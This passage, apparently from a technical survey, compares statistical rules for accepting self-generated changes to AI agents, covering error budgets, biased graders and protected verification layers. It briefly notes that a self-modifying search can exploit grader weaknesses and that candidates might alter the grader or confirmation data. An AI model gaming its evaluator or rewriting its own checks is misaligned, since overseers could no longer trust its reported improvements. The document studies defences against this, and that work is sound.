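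With a stake of one half, unlimited questions may not be enough to get a real improvement accepted. A loss halves the money and a win adds only 50%, so the money tends to shrink unless wins make up more than 63% of the changed outcomes. A run of 60 wins and 40 losses is good evidence of a real improvement, but it would leave 3% of the starting money. A candidate that wins 60% of its changed outcomes in the long run has less than an even chance of ever being accepted, although its true gain is 4 points when one outcome in five changes.

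A smaller stake would detect such gains but be slower to accept large ones. Wu and colleagues split the starting money equally among stakes of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and use the total, so they don't have to choose one. If only one of the four does well, it has to reach 80 instead of 20. The developer has to fix the split before the test, because picking the best stake afterwards breaks the guarantee.

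### What PACE achieved in experiments

ZayxShawn compared PACE with a rule that keeps any change that raises the score and with a paired test of fixed size. The agents were Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, solving primary-school maths problems. A separate model proposed one change to the prompt per round. The acceptance rules used the same 40 development questions throughout, and ZayxShawn checked each accepted change on 120 questions that the rules never used. A change counted as a false acceptance if accuracy on those 120 questions did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

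In the first set of experiments, the starting prompt contained a damaging instruction. Removing it was known to be a large improvement, and that proposal was mixed in with ordinary ones. In the second, no large improvement was available, and the agents generated their answers partly at random. The table gives averages over five runs for the first set and three for the second.

| Experiment | Model size | Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances | Change in accuracy |
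|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known improvement | 1.5 billion | Higher score | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| | 3 billion | Higher score | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| No large improvement | 0.5 billion | Higher score | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 points |
| | 1.5 billion | Higher score | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points |
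| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 point |
| | 3 billion | Higher score | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points |
| | | PACE | 0 | None | 0 points |

When a known improvement was available, 33% of the changes accepted by the higher-score rule were harmful for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 10% were harmful for the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE had an average advantage of 20 points on the larger model, but ZayxShawn does not treat this difference as established, and the higher-score rule's results on that model varied by about 30 points between runs.

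The 33% figures for PACE should be read with caution because they are based on very few acceptances. An average of 0.3 acceptances over three runs means one acceptance in total, which the check apparently marked as false. Even when none of five acceptances is false, the underlying share of acceptances that are false could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. False acceptances did not always do damage, as the 3-billion-parameter model accepted 13 useless changes per run without becoming measurably worse.

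Most of the benefit seems to come from requiring strong evidence, whether or not the test can stop early. The fixed-size paired test also accepted only the known improvement, and it averaged less than one acceptance per run when no large improvement was available. ZayxShawn says the fixed-size test did worse at other settings but publishes no figures for those settings. PACE kept the known improvement and made no false acceptances when ZayxShawn varied α from 1% to 10% and the number of questions from 20 to 80.

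PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the higher-score rule, 1,712 instead of 2,080 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The source of this saving is unclear, because the published algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate, which happened about once per run and could save at most 32 of the 40 questions. A developer can also safely reject candidates early, for example when a candidate could not reach the threshold even by winning every remaining question.

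When the known improvement was smaller, at 18 points, PACE's strict threshold made it miss some of the gain. PACE gained 14 points with no false acceptances, while the higher-score rule gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful. The pattern was similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions. When no large improvement was available on these tasks, the higher-score rule accepted 12 to 16 changes per run, of which 67% to 93% were false acceptances, and PACE accepted none.

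One independent researcher ran these small experiments, using three to five runs per condition and one family of small models, and changing only prompts. They show convincingly that the higher-score rule accepts many useless changes, but they provide much less evidence about how often PACE would miss modest improvements to a large agent that rewrites its own code.

The mathematical guarantee covers each candidate separately, so the chance of at least one false acceptance still grows over a long run. It also requires outcomes that did not shape the candidate. If a proposer knows that the incumbent failed eight particular questions and writes their answers into the prompt, the candidate gets eight wins and passes, even if it is no better at anything else. The proof therefore does not cover PACE's own loop, which reuses its development questions. A developer can keep the guarantee by applying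 the same betting rule to fresh confirmation tasks.

### Planned looks or continuous monitoring

The next table gives approximate figures for a direct comparison using the sample protocol's primary test. It assumes a true gain of 8 points, a required minimum gain of 2 points, changes in one outcome in five, a false positive rate of 2.5% and at most 600 tasks. For the e-process, each result counts as 1, 0 or −1, and the program subtracts 0.02 from it before betting so that the candidate has to beat the minimum.

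| Plan | Power | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One analysis at the end | 92% | 600 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming boundary | 91% | 430 |
| Five looks, Pocock boundary | 85% | 365 |
| E-process checked after every task, stake 0.3 | 82% | 350 |

If a full test is cheap and finishes within an hour, a single analysis at the end is best because it has the most power and needs no special boundaries. When tasks are expensive and the developer expects a moderate gain, five looks with the O'Brien–Fleming boundary save more than a quarter of the tasks on a good candidate and lose about one percentage point of power. Adding a nonbinding futility rule also saves tasks on bad candidates.

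The e-process is most useful when the gain could be very large or the developer cannot say how many tasks will be available. If a candidate changes 30% of outcomes and nearly all the changes are wins, an e-process with a stake of 0.5 would accept it after about 40 tasks, well before the first planned look, at 120 tasks. It can also continue past 600 tasks if the result is inconclusive, provided the new tasks are fresh and the program carries the score over instead of resetting it to 1. But in the table's example, raising the stake from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut the power to about two-thirds.

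A protocol that tests an agent continuously should set a maximum number of tasks and keep the incumbent version if the test hasn't reached a decision by then. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that factories used Abraham Wald's sequential test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials. One likely reason is that the test can go on indefinitely when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses it compares.

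Only the custodian's program should have access to the running score during the test. The stopping time should stay hidden too, because a proposer that learns its candidate passed after 40 tasks can infer that the gain was very large. The developer can prevent this by releasing every verdict at a fixed time. Stopping early then still saves computing costs, but it no longer makes decisions faster.

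## Limiting errors over an open-ended series of changes

Each test described so far limits the chance of a false acceptance for one candidate, but a self-modifying agent may test hundreds. If 20 worthless candidates each face an independent test with a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 60 such candidates, the chance is 95%.

Tests within one run are rarely independent, because successive candidates resemble each other and often share an incumbent. If k related tests are each run at level α, the chance of at least one false positive can be anywhere from α to kα, capped at 100%, according to *Tacet* (2026), which describes a programming language that keeps count of such errors. A developer who doesn't know how the tests are related has to plan for kα.

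Retesting the same candidate also adds to the total chance of error. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives the example of an unreliable checker that wrongly passes an invalid candidate one time in four. If the candidate is tested three times independently and one pass is enough, it is accepted with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%. Requiring two passes out of three cuts this to 5/32, or about 16%. Lu's error budget therefore covers every selection decision in the run, including rejections.

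### One error budget for the whole run

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than carrying on unchanged. For a system that learns from noisy data, the mathematical model and proof this requires are very hard to obtain. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues first posted in October 2025 and revised in September 2026, replaces the proof with a statistical test. The resulting claim is weaker because it covers one chosen measure and allows a small probability of error.

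Its main purpose is to limit the *run-level error rate*, the probability of at least one false acceptance in the entire series. The protocol has five steps:

1. The proposer generates candidates, and the developer may screen them on development data.
2. The developer picks one and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule, the sampling rule and the test.
3. The program opens a numbered test and sets aside part of the error budget for it before revealing any results.
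4. The program compares the two versions on new samples. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence reaches the threshold and the files match the ones it tested.
5. The program records the result and the error it spent, even if the test failed or broke off. The search continues from whichever version is now in use.

If the total error budget is δ, test number k may use α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the intermediate terms cancel and the first K shares add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K+1)], which is always less than δ.

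The proof that the run-level error rate stays below δ is short:

1. Take everything that happened before test k as given. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the test passes it with probability at most α_k.
2. Test k therefore produces a false acceptance with probability at most α_k, averaged over everything that could have happened earlier.
3. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events are related. Here that sum is at most δ.

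The proposer may learn from every earlier result, provided each new test is still valid given that history. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is a real improvement, so the agent's true score never falls. This holds only if the measure and the population of tasks stay the same, and if no candidate can alter the grader, the confirmation data or the record of how much of δ has been used. It doesn't guarantee progress, because a rule that rejects every change also meets this standard.

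### What later candidates need

According to Wu and colleagues, the sample for a fixed-size test is always large enough if the number of paired tests exceeds (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))², where μ is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. For a gain of 2 points and 90% power, this comes to about 59,000 paired tests at the first candidate's level of 2.5%, and about 92,000 at the tenth candidate's level.

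Like Lonkar's bounds, this formula is very conservative. If one outcome in five changes, the usual approximation gives about 5,200 for the first candidate and 10,600 for the tenth. The next table applies it to the coding agent's primary test, assuming a true gain of 8 points and a required minimum of 2.

| Candidate | Permitted error | Tasks for 90% power | Power with 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
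| 1st | 2.5% | 570 | 92% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 730 | 83% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 1,140 | 51% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 1,750 | 14% |

The hundredth candidate gets about one five-thousandth of the first one's error allowance but needs only three times as many tasks. A shrinking allowance is therefore workable if the developer can keep enlarging the tests. If every test stays at 600 tasks, the rule will reject most later improvements of this size.

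The best schedule depends on how many tests the developer expects. With a firm limit of 100 candidates, the developer can give each an equal allowance of 0.05%, which yields 52% power at 600 tasks for every candidate. From the tenth candidate onwards, this allowance is larger than the one under the declining schedule. Lu mentions a schedule that halves the allowance each time. It also suits a run of unknown length, but the allowance shrinks so fast that the hundredth candidate would need about 9,100 tasks.

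Screening proposals on development data saves error budget because only confirmation tests use it. If screening eliminates 90 of 100 proposals, the last survivor gets the tenth confirmation test instead of the hundredth. But a crude screen can discard good candidates. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a screen based on four observations passed only 39% of candidates with a modest real gain.

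### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated the areas under 36 curves with Simpson's rule, which divides each curve into intervals and fits parabolas to them. Each proposal changed the number of intervals, and the score was the share of areas correct to within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds at each tolerance.

| Tolerance | Acceptance rule | Series with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per series |
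|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Higher score on eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| | 5% error for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| | 5% error for the whole series | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Higher score on eight comparisons | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| | 5% error for each candidate | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| | 5% error for the whole series | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

At the looser tolerance, the run-level rule prevented many harmful changes and ended up 2 points higher, but it used nine times as many comparisons. At the tighter tolerance, it used three times as many and gained nothing. The rule never did better than testing each candidate separately at 5%.

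The second experiment simulated series of changes that could help, do nothing or cause harm. The run-level rule led to a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of series, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when each candidate had its own 5% test. The rate for separate tests stayed this low over 40 rounds partly because the betting test passed worthless candidates only about 1% of the time. Nearly all the errors that the run-level rule prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. Separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one series in 2,000.

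The run-level rule also rejected more good changes. When the best candidates gained 0.25 on the simulation's scale, it accepted 5.0 good changes per series instead of 5.4 and used 20% more comparisons. When the best gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3, and the agent made a quarter as much progress. For a gain of 0.10, the test's power was 28.7% at a 5% error rate and 4.6% at the stricter rate set for the tenth candidate. Even the best possible test on the same 512 observations would have had 14.6% power at that stricter rate, so a better test would have recovered only part of the loss.

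The third experiment was the two-attempt image-classifier run from an earlier section, which used the ImageNet-100 dataset. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses against the incumbent and passed easily at 2.5%. The second had 401 wins and 405 losses and failed at 0.83%. It would also have failed at 5%, so the run-level budget changed neither decision. Each confirmation test took about 32 seconds of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training. The experiment shows that the protocol works in a real training loop, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

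Wu and colleagues no longer count several results from their earlier work as certified improvements because the recorded evidence did not meet their method's standard, though the changes may have been real improvements. One result was a 40-proposal ImageNet-100 run that had adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. When they checked the second change under plausible assumptions, its average gain was 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the lower bound was between −0.34 and −0.23. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, a measured gain of 2.2 points had a lower bound of −66 points. The published graphs for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, did not support acceptance either.

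*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* reports a longer experiment, in which a language model tuned a program that classifies forest land. The experiment tested each rule in 30 runs of 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. The table gives the total number of false acceptances and the average final gain, measured on separate data.

| Acceptance rule | False, 2,000 test items | Gain | False, 10,000 test items | Gain |
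|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of up to eight, if it beats the incumbent | 75 | 7.0 points | 71 | 7.2 points |
| 5% error for each candidate | 4 | 6.5 points | 3 | 7.2 points |
| 5% split equally over the run | 0 | 2.4 points | 0 | 6.9 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.0 points | 0 | 7.2 points |

Splitting the error budget equally lost about two-thirds of the possible gain with 2,000 test items, and very little with 10,000. REUSE, the rule that the paper proposes, lost none, even though it also limits the error for the whole run and accounts for reuse of the same test items. One likely reason is that it uses much more of its budget early in the search, when the largest improvements often come. In the first round, it allows each candidate an error of up to 0.16%, 50 times the equal share.

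The rule that simply took the best score also gained as much as REUSE, despite making 75 false acceptances. Most of them evidently did little lasting damage on this task.

### Choosing which errors to limit

A developer can limit the chance of error in each decision, the chance of any error in the run, the proportion of acceptances that are false, or the errors within a moving window. ZayxShawn's PACE limits the chance of error in each decision, so its standard of evidence stays the same throughout a run.

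Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds the Statistical Gödel Machine's test into a larger agent and defends controlling errors over the whole run because an accepted edit is irreversible. Wu and colleagues now say more cautiously that a developer can often restore an old version, but cannot recover the computing time spent or the opportunities missed on another path. Sengupta left the test out of the live software-repair system because it took too long to run, and leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when the agent's own changes alter the tasks it receives.

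The third approach comes from research that tests thousands of hypotheses and can tolerate some false discoveries. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of accepted findings that are false. A common method for tests that arrive one at a time is *alpha-investing*, which *SCORE* (2026) describes as treating the error budget as wealth. Each test uses some of the budget, and each acceptance restores some.

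Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, adapt this idea to self-modifying agents. Their rule, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. In their experiments the limit was 30% over 30 rounds, so by default each round uses 1 percentage point of it. The error rate allowed in a round is 1% multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, so it rises from 1% before the first acceptance to 5% after the fourth. The expected proportion stays within the limit because a false acceptance that comes after four earlier acceptances can make up at most one-fifth of the final total.

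A language model can assign a larger share of the total error allowance to a promising candidate before its test begins. If the allocation is poor, the run may miss improvements, but the limit on false acceptances still holds.

TRUST gained 24.8 points on average across three benchmarks and two models, with five runs for each combination. On average, 2.8% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on separate test questions. Accepting every change that raised the score gained 23.6 points, but 45.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement. PACE gained 22.4 points, with a false acceptance rate of about 1%, lower than TRUST's. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in 60 runs.

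That comparison put the Statistical Gödel Machine at a disadvantage because each benchmark had only 200 validation questions. With a run-level budget of 5%, a Hoeffding test on all 200 requires a measured gain of 19 points from the first candidate and 28 from the tenth. TRUST also had an easier standard, since it required evidence only that a candidate was less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine required evidence of an improvement. TRUST's formal guarantee is therefore much weaker than its results. It allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose 10 points or more, and does not limit smaller losses. It also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing questions, which Gao and colleagues have no method of estimating from the data.

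The fourth approach, from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of recent time. Once a test leaves the window, its share of the error budget becomes available for new tests. Control is strictest when the window is infinitely long and weakest when it covers one period.

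The table compares the four approaches for a series of 100 worthless candidates, with a limit of 5% in each case.

| What the rule limits | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Error of each decision | About five false acceptances |
| Any error in the run | A 5% chance of one or more false acceptances |
| Proportion of acceptances that are false | The same 5% chance, because every acceptance would be false |
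| Expected errors in any 15 successive tests | About 0.3 false acceptances on average, rising as the run continues |

A limit on the proportion of accepted changes that are false allows more false acceptances only as the agent finds more real improvements. After 50 real improvements, a 5% limit would allow two or three false acceptances.

The choice should depend on how much harm a false acceptance would do. If a useless prompt edit is harmless and easy to undo, separate tests or a limit on the proportion of false acceptances will preserve more improvements. Run-level control suits changes that could do serious damage or that later changes will build on. A developer can also use both, with run-level control for harmful changes and a looser limit for merely useless ones. The simulations support this division, since run-level control mostly prevented changes that had no effect.

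### When the budget runs low

A run-level error budget shrinks with every test and is never replenished. If the first 50 candidates are worthless, the fifty-first gets an error allowance of 0.002%, however good it is. REUSE has to allow for every possible history of decisions, so its threshold tightens even faster. With 10,000 test items and changes in one outcome in five, the smallest gain it can reliably detect rises from about 1.7 points in the first round to about 3.8 points by round 100, after three acceptances.

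Feng and colleagues use the term "alpha-death" for an error budget that a rule uses up but never replenishes. Limiting the proportion of false acceptances only delays the problem. *A Regret Perspective on Online Multiple Testing* (2026) notes that long periods with few real effects can deplete this kind of budget too, pushing the permitted error towards zero. A self-modifying agent may well go through such a period once it has made the easy improvements.

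Wu and colleagues prove that under some conditions a run can accept only finitely many changes, even if it goes on forever. The proof assumes that no set of results from a single test is more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a worthless change. A test that passes worthless changes with probability α_k then passes real improvements with probability at most C × α_k. Summing over the whole run gives at most C × δ acceptances on average. If each test consists of ten wins or losses, C is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a 5% budget (δ = 0.05) allows an average of at most about 51 acceptances. With 512 results per test, the limit is too large to indicate when acceptances will stop in practice.

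The result doesn't apply if the tests can keep growing. A fixed measure also limits progress. In a variant of the acceptance rule from Cai and colleagues, each change must improve the score by a minimum amount. If that minimum is 2 percentage points, an agent that starts at 50% can make at most 25 genuine improvements before reaching 100%.

If a developer gives each of 20 successive series a new 5% budget, the chance of at least one false acceptance can again reach 64%. A developer whose budget is nearly gone may still be tempted to reset it, perhaps because the agent has a new underlying model or the program has restarted. Wu and colleagues therefore require that a restart not reset the test count, and that the program reserve each test's share of the budget before it receives any results. Otherwise a crash could erase a failed attempt from the record.

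A developer who expects to restart can divide the error budget in advance, for example into 1% for each of five series, and keep the 5% guarantee across all of them. Drug regulators allow a new error budget for each trial, as Feng and colleagues point out. This limits the chance of error in each trial, but not the chance that a company will ever win approval for a drug that doesn't work. An agent developer can adopt the same policy, but should then claim an error rate for each series, not for the agent's lifetime.

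## Checking graders and test conditions that the agent can influence

An error budget covers only mistakes due to chance. It relies on the scores measuring what the developer cares about and on the test tasks resembling those the agent will face after the change. A self-modifying agent can affect both conditions, whether or not anyone intends it to.

### Why more data cannot cure a biased grader

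Suppose the current version of the coding agent and a candidate replacement each fail to repair half of the bugs. The hidden tests miss one in ten of the current version's bad repairs but one in five of the candidate's, because the candidate's edits handle only the inputs that tests usually check. The candidate's measured pass rate is then 5 points higher, although both versions repair the same share of bugs.

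The sample protocol requires a lower bound above 2 points. With 600 tasks, this candidate passes about 38% of the time. With 6,000, it passes more than 99.9% of the time, because the larger sample narrows the margin of error without correcting the wrong estimate. Errors that affect both versions at the same rate make a real gain look smaller but don't create a false one.

A search that keeps whatever scores highest also tends to find the grader's weaknesses. Shah and Kathrotia describe this happening on coding and terminal benchmarks.

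Many developers check a language-model grader by measuring how often it agrees with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that a grader with high agreement can still produce false positives. In simulations with ratings on a scale, false positives were most likely when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". One likely reason is that such a grader makes few random errors, so even a slight preference for one version looks statistically significant. For yes-or-no grading, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one simulated grader with an agreement score of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%.

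### Subtracting the grader's optimism

Lonkar's acceptance rule includes an allowance for grader error. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calculates it from a second sample of tasks, which a trusted reference procedure also scores. The reference could be a panel of human reviewers or a slower and more thorough set of tests. For each measure, the method has four steps:

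1. Draw n fresh confirmation tasks and score both versions with the everyday grader. Call the average difference d̄.
2. Draw a separate sample of m tasks and score both versions with both the everyday grader and the reference procedure. For each task, subtract the difference found by the reference from the difference found by the everyday grader. The average, w̄, estimates the grader's optimism about the candidate.
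3. Calculate an upper bound on that optimism: U = w̄ + √(8 ln(1/c) / m).
4. Subtract it from the lower bound on the measured gain: L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − U.

Here e and c are the error allowances for the two samples. The probability that L exceeds the true gain, as the reference procedure would measure it, is at most e + c.

For the first candidate in a run with three measures and a 5% error budget, e and c are each about 0.5%. Suppose each sample has 20,000 tasks, the measured gain is 15 points and the estimated optimism is 4 points. The two allowances for chance are 2.3 and 4.6 points. Then L = 15 − 2.3 − 4 − 4.6 = 4.1 points, which exceeds a 2-point minimum, so the candidate passes.

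Lonkar tested the correction in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns per condition, each with ten candidates. Each candidate had an even chance of being good, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a loss of 0.10. The rule required a gain of at least 0.05. When the grader's optimism was 0.25, harmful candidates seemed to gain 0.15. The uncorrected rule accepted at least one of them in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, and the corrected rule accepted none.

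By chance, about three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate, so the uncorrected rule evidently failed in almost every campaign where it could. Its result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tasks per sample. When the optimism was 0.10, harmful candidates showed no apparent gain and neither rule accepted any. The size of the difference between the rules therefore depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation.

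The corrected rule accepted every good candidate when the samples had 20,000 tasks or more. With 5,000 tasks, it accepted 53% of good candidates when the grader was unbiased, 76% when the grader's optimism was 0.10, and 66% when it was 0.25. The correction cancels out optimism, so optimism can't explain these differences. The formulas imply a rate of about 68% in all three cases, and Lonkar offers no other explanation, so these three figures are not a reliable guide to the rule's power.

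The correction also depends on the second sample being representative of the confirmation tasks. In another test, the grader's optimism was 0.25 on the confirmation tasks but 0.05 on the second sample, and the corrected rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. Lonkar calls for a new second sample for every candidate, because a change in writing style may alter how the grader responds. Lonkar has not yet tested the correction on a real agent.

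### Getting more from a few trusted scores

The second sample takes a lot of work to score, and under Lonkar's bounds that work isn't worthwhile. To confirm a gain 10 points above the threshold, the planning formula gives about 17,000 tasks for the first sample and 68,000 for the second, for each measure of the first candidate. The reference procedure has to score both versions on all 68,000 tasks. If the developer used only those trusted scores and ignored the everyday grader, the same kind of bound would need only about 4,200 tasks.

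An everyday grader is worth using only if it follows the reference closely and the statistical method takes advantage of that. Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which scores every task with the automatic grader, has people score a random subset, and uses the subset to correct the overall result. The number of human scores that the combined data is worth is approximately

N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)],

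where N is the number of tasks, N_lab is the number that people score, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and theirs. With 2,000 tasks, 200 human scores and ρ² = 0.6, the data is worth about 435 human scores. With ρ² = 0.2, it is worth only about 244. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and dropping the grader below 0.2.

People must score both versions on the same randomly chosen tasks, and the developer must tune the grader on other data. If someone adjusts the grader's prompt after seeing where its scores differ from the human scores, the correction will underestimate the grader's errors. Arawjo's simulations kept false positives near the intended 5%, but they did not involve agents that modify themselves.

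*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a different method for certifying that a single version's failure rate is below a limit. The method uses human labels to estimate how often the grader flags real failures and how often it flags good answers, then adjusts the limit for those rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the grader flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. For a version exactly at the limit, the grader would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of answers.

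The test then subtracts a margin for chance. With 10,000 graded answers and exactly known error rates, the version passes if the grader flags fewer than about 29%. If those rates come from 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the cut-off falls to about 25%. The shortage of human labels matters much more here than the size of the automatic test. The method usually has less power than prediction-powered inference, but it shows which kind of mistake the grader makes. To compare two versions this way, a developer would have to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each, because the candidate may be better at getting bad answers past the grader.

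### When the grader helps to choose the changes

Correcting a grader's scores is harder when the same grader has guided the search for candidates. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI judge becomes part of the intervention once its scores decide which prompt a hospital uses or how a model is trained. Evidence that the judge agrees with doctors is then not enough, because the claim being tested is about the changes that result from using its scores.

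Their main example is software that writes notes of medical visits. One note omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't mention follow-up advice, the note can pass. If the team then keeps whichever prompt scores highest, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve. Adding the missing criterion may not be enough, because in one study they cite, judges built to eight different designs could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.

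Another study they cite shows that a judge's verdict on a change can be misleading. A new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore ask for an independent test of each change that a judge has driven:

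- The new version competes directly with the one it would replace, on sealed cases that played no part in development.
- The assessors had no role in building the judge or choosing the candidate, and they see neither the judge's scores nor which version produced each answer.
- The team sets the criteria for acceptance in advance and assesses harms and failures in particular groups of patients separately.

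The amount of evidence should depend on the possible harm, the number of patients affected and how easily the hospital could reverse the change. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their requirements as proposals whose feasibility and benefits still need testing.

Clinical trials provide some evidence for blinding assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares treatment effects, measured as odds ratios, between trials with and without blinded assessors. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratios from unblinded assessors were on average 0.64 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A bias of that size would make a useless treatment seem to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 36%. For subjective and objective outcomes combined, the ratio was 1.01, practically no difference. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found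 moderately certain evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate treatment effects, based on trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes.

Blinding therefore matters most for an agent when grading takes judgement, and much less when a program checks whether a file exists. Removing the version's label may not be enough to blind an assessor, who may recognise the version by its style.

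Screening proposals on development data with a quick judge means that only the few remaining candidates need human review or thorough tests. If the same judge also made the final decision, its scores would mostly confirm that the search had found proposals that score well with that judge.

### Revising the grader itself

Sooner or later a developer will find a fault in the grader and want to fix it. If the agent proposes the fix, a faulty new grader may be judged on evidence that it selected itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot that explored on its own. In one run, a saved program for recognising success classed 699 later attempts as successful, but about 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The fault was an ordinary error and involved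 no tampering. Testing the program on the attempts it had selected would have been circular, so a new grader needs to be tested against results that the agent can't rewrite, such as raw measurements or human review.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that the developer score the same frozen candidates with the old grader, the new grader and a protected reference. Suppose the two graders disagree about 12 of 50 old candidates. If the new grader matches the reference on 11 of the 12, the revision is probably an improvement. If it matches on only five, the revision has mainly changed which candidates pass.

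Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, let the agent edit its local scorer but not the outside evaluator. Their system accepts an edit only if it resolves more of the recorded disagreements between the two without breaking cases that already worked. On one geometry problem, the scorer needed two repairs because the first fixed only the disagreements found by then. This method works when the outside evaluator is accurate, as it is for a geometry problem, but gives less protection when that evaluator is a language model.

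A new grader also changes the meaning of earlier results. Wu and colleagues point out that a change to the rule needs its own justification, because evidence gathered under the old rule does not authorise it.

### When adopting a change alters the tasks

Even with a perfect grader, test results may stop applying once the developer adopts the candidate, because adopting it can change the conditions it works in. Suppose 80% of the coding agent's bug reports are simple and 20% are difficult. A candidate gains 10 points on the simple ones and loses 5 on the difficult ones, for an average gain of 7 points. Customers notice that it fixes simple bugs quickly and start sending it harder ones too. Once half the reports are difficult, the average gain is only 2.5 points, even though the original test was correct for the tasks it sampled.

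The research field of *performative prediction* studies systems whose decisions change the data they later face. Sengupta draws on it in SEA, the agent architecture released in July 2026 that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. SEA's test for edits to the harness runs both versions on the same tasks and calculates

adjusted bound = lower bound on the gain − ε × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' scores, the average amount one set of scores would have to move to match the other. The setting ε represents how strongly a change in the agent alters its future data. SEA accepts the edit if the adjusted bound is no lower than a small permitted loss. It also widens the margin of error if the incumbent's scores show a trend.

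For pass-or-fail scores, W is the difference in pass rates, so the adjustment subtracts more from large gains than from small ones. If a candidate gains 8 points with a lower bound of 3, and ε is 0.5, the adjustment subtracts 4 points and leaves a bound of −1. In the example of the changing bug reports, it would subtract 7ε points, which covers the later drop of 4.5 points only if ε is at least 0.64. Nobody would know that value in advance, and the test can't measure it because both versions receive the same tasks before any customer has reacted.

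Sengupta acknowledges these limits. Each statistical component has published support, but there is no proof that the combination keeps its error guarantee when the agent writes its own proposals and its edits shift the data. The value of ε is an assumption, and SEA has no valid way to estimate it during a run.

The live coding experiments also provide little evidence about the gate, because Sengupta left it out of the full system. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other scheduled components combined. In a separate run with the gate as the only active component, it accepted no edits, so the system was effectively the same as in a control run. That run solved 36 of 52 tasks, while the control solved 29. The seven-task difference must be due to chance, and it is larger than the five-task gain that Sengupta attributes to the full system on the same model.

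Until someone can estimate ε reliably, a direct check is safer. After adopting a change, the developer can draw new tasks from the agent's current work and run both the new version and its predecessor on them. In the example, this would show that the 7-point gain had shrunk to 2.5.

### What must stay beyond the agent's reach

A grader's calibration holds only while the grader stays as the developer left it. Wu and colleagues place the parts that accept or reject changes in a *protected verification layer*, which no candidate may bypass or rewrite. The table also includes the logs that a monitor or auditor needs.

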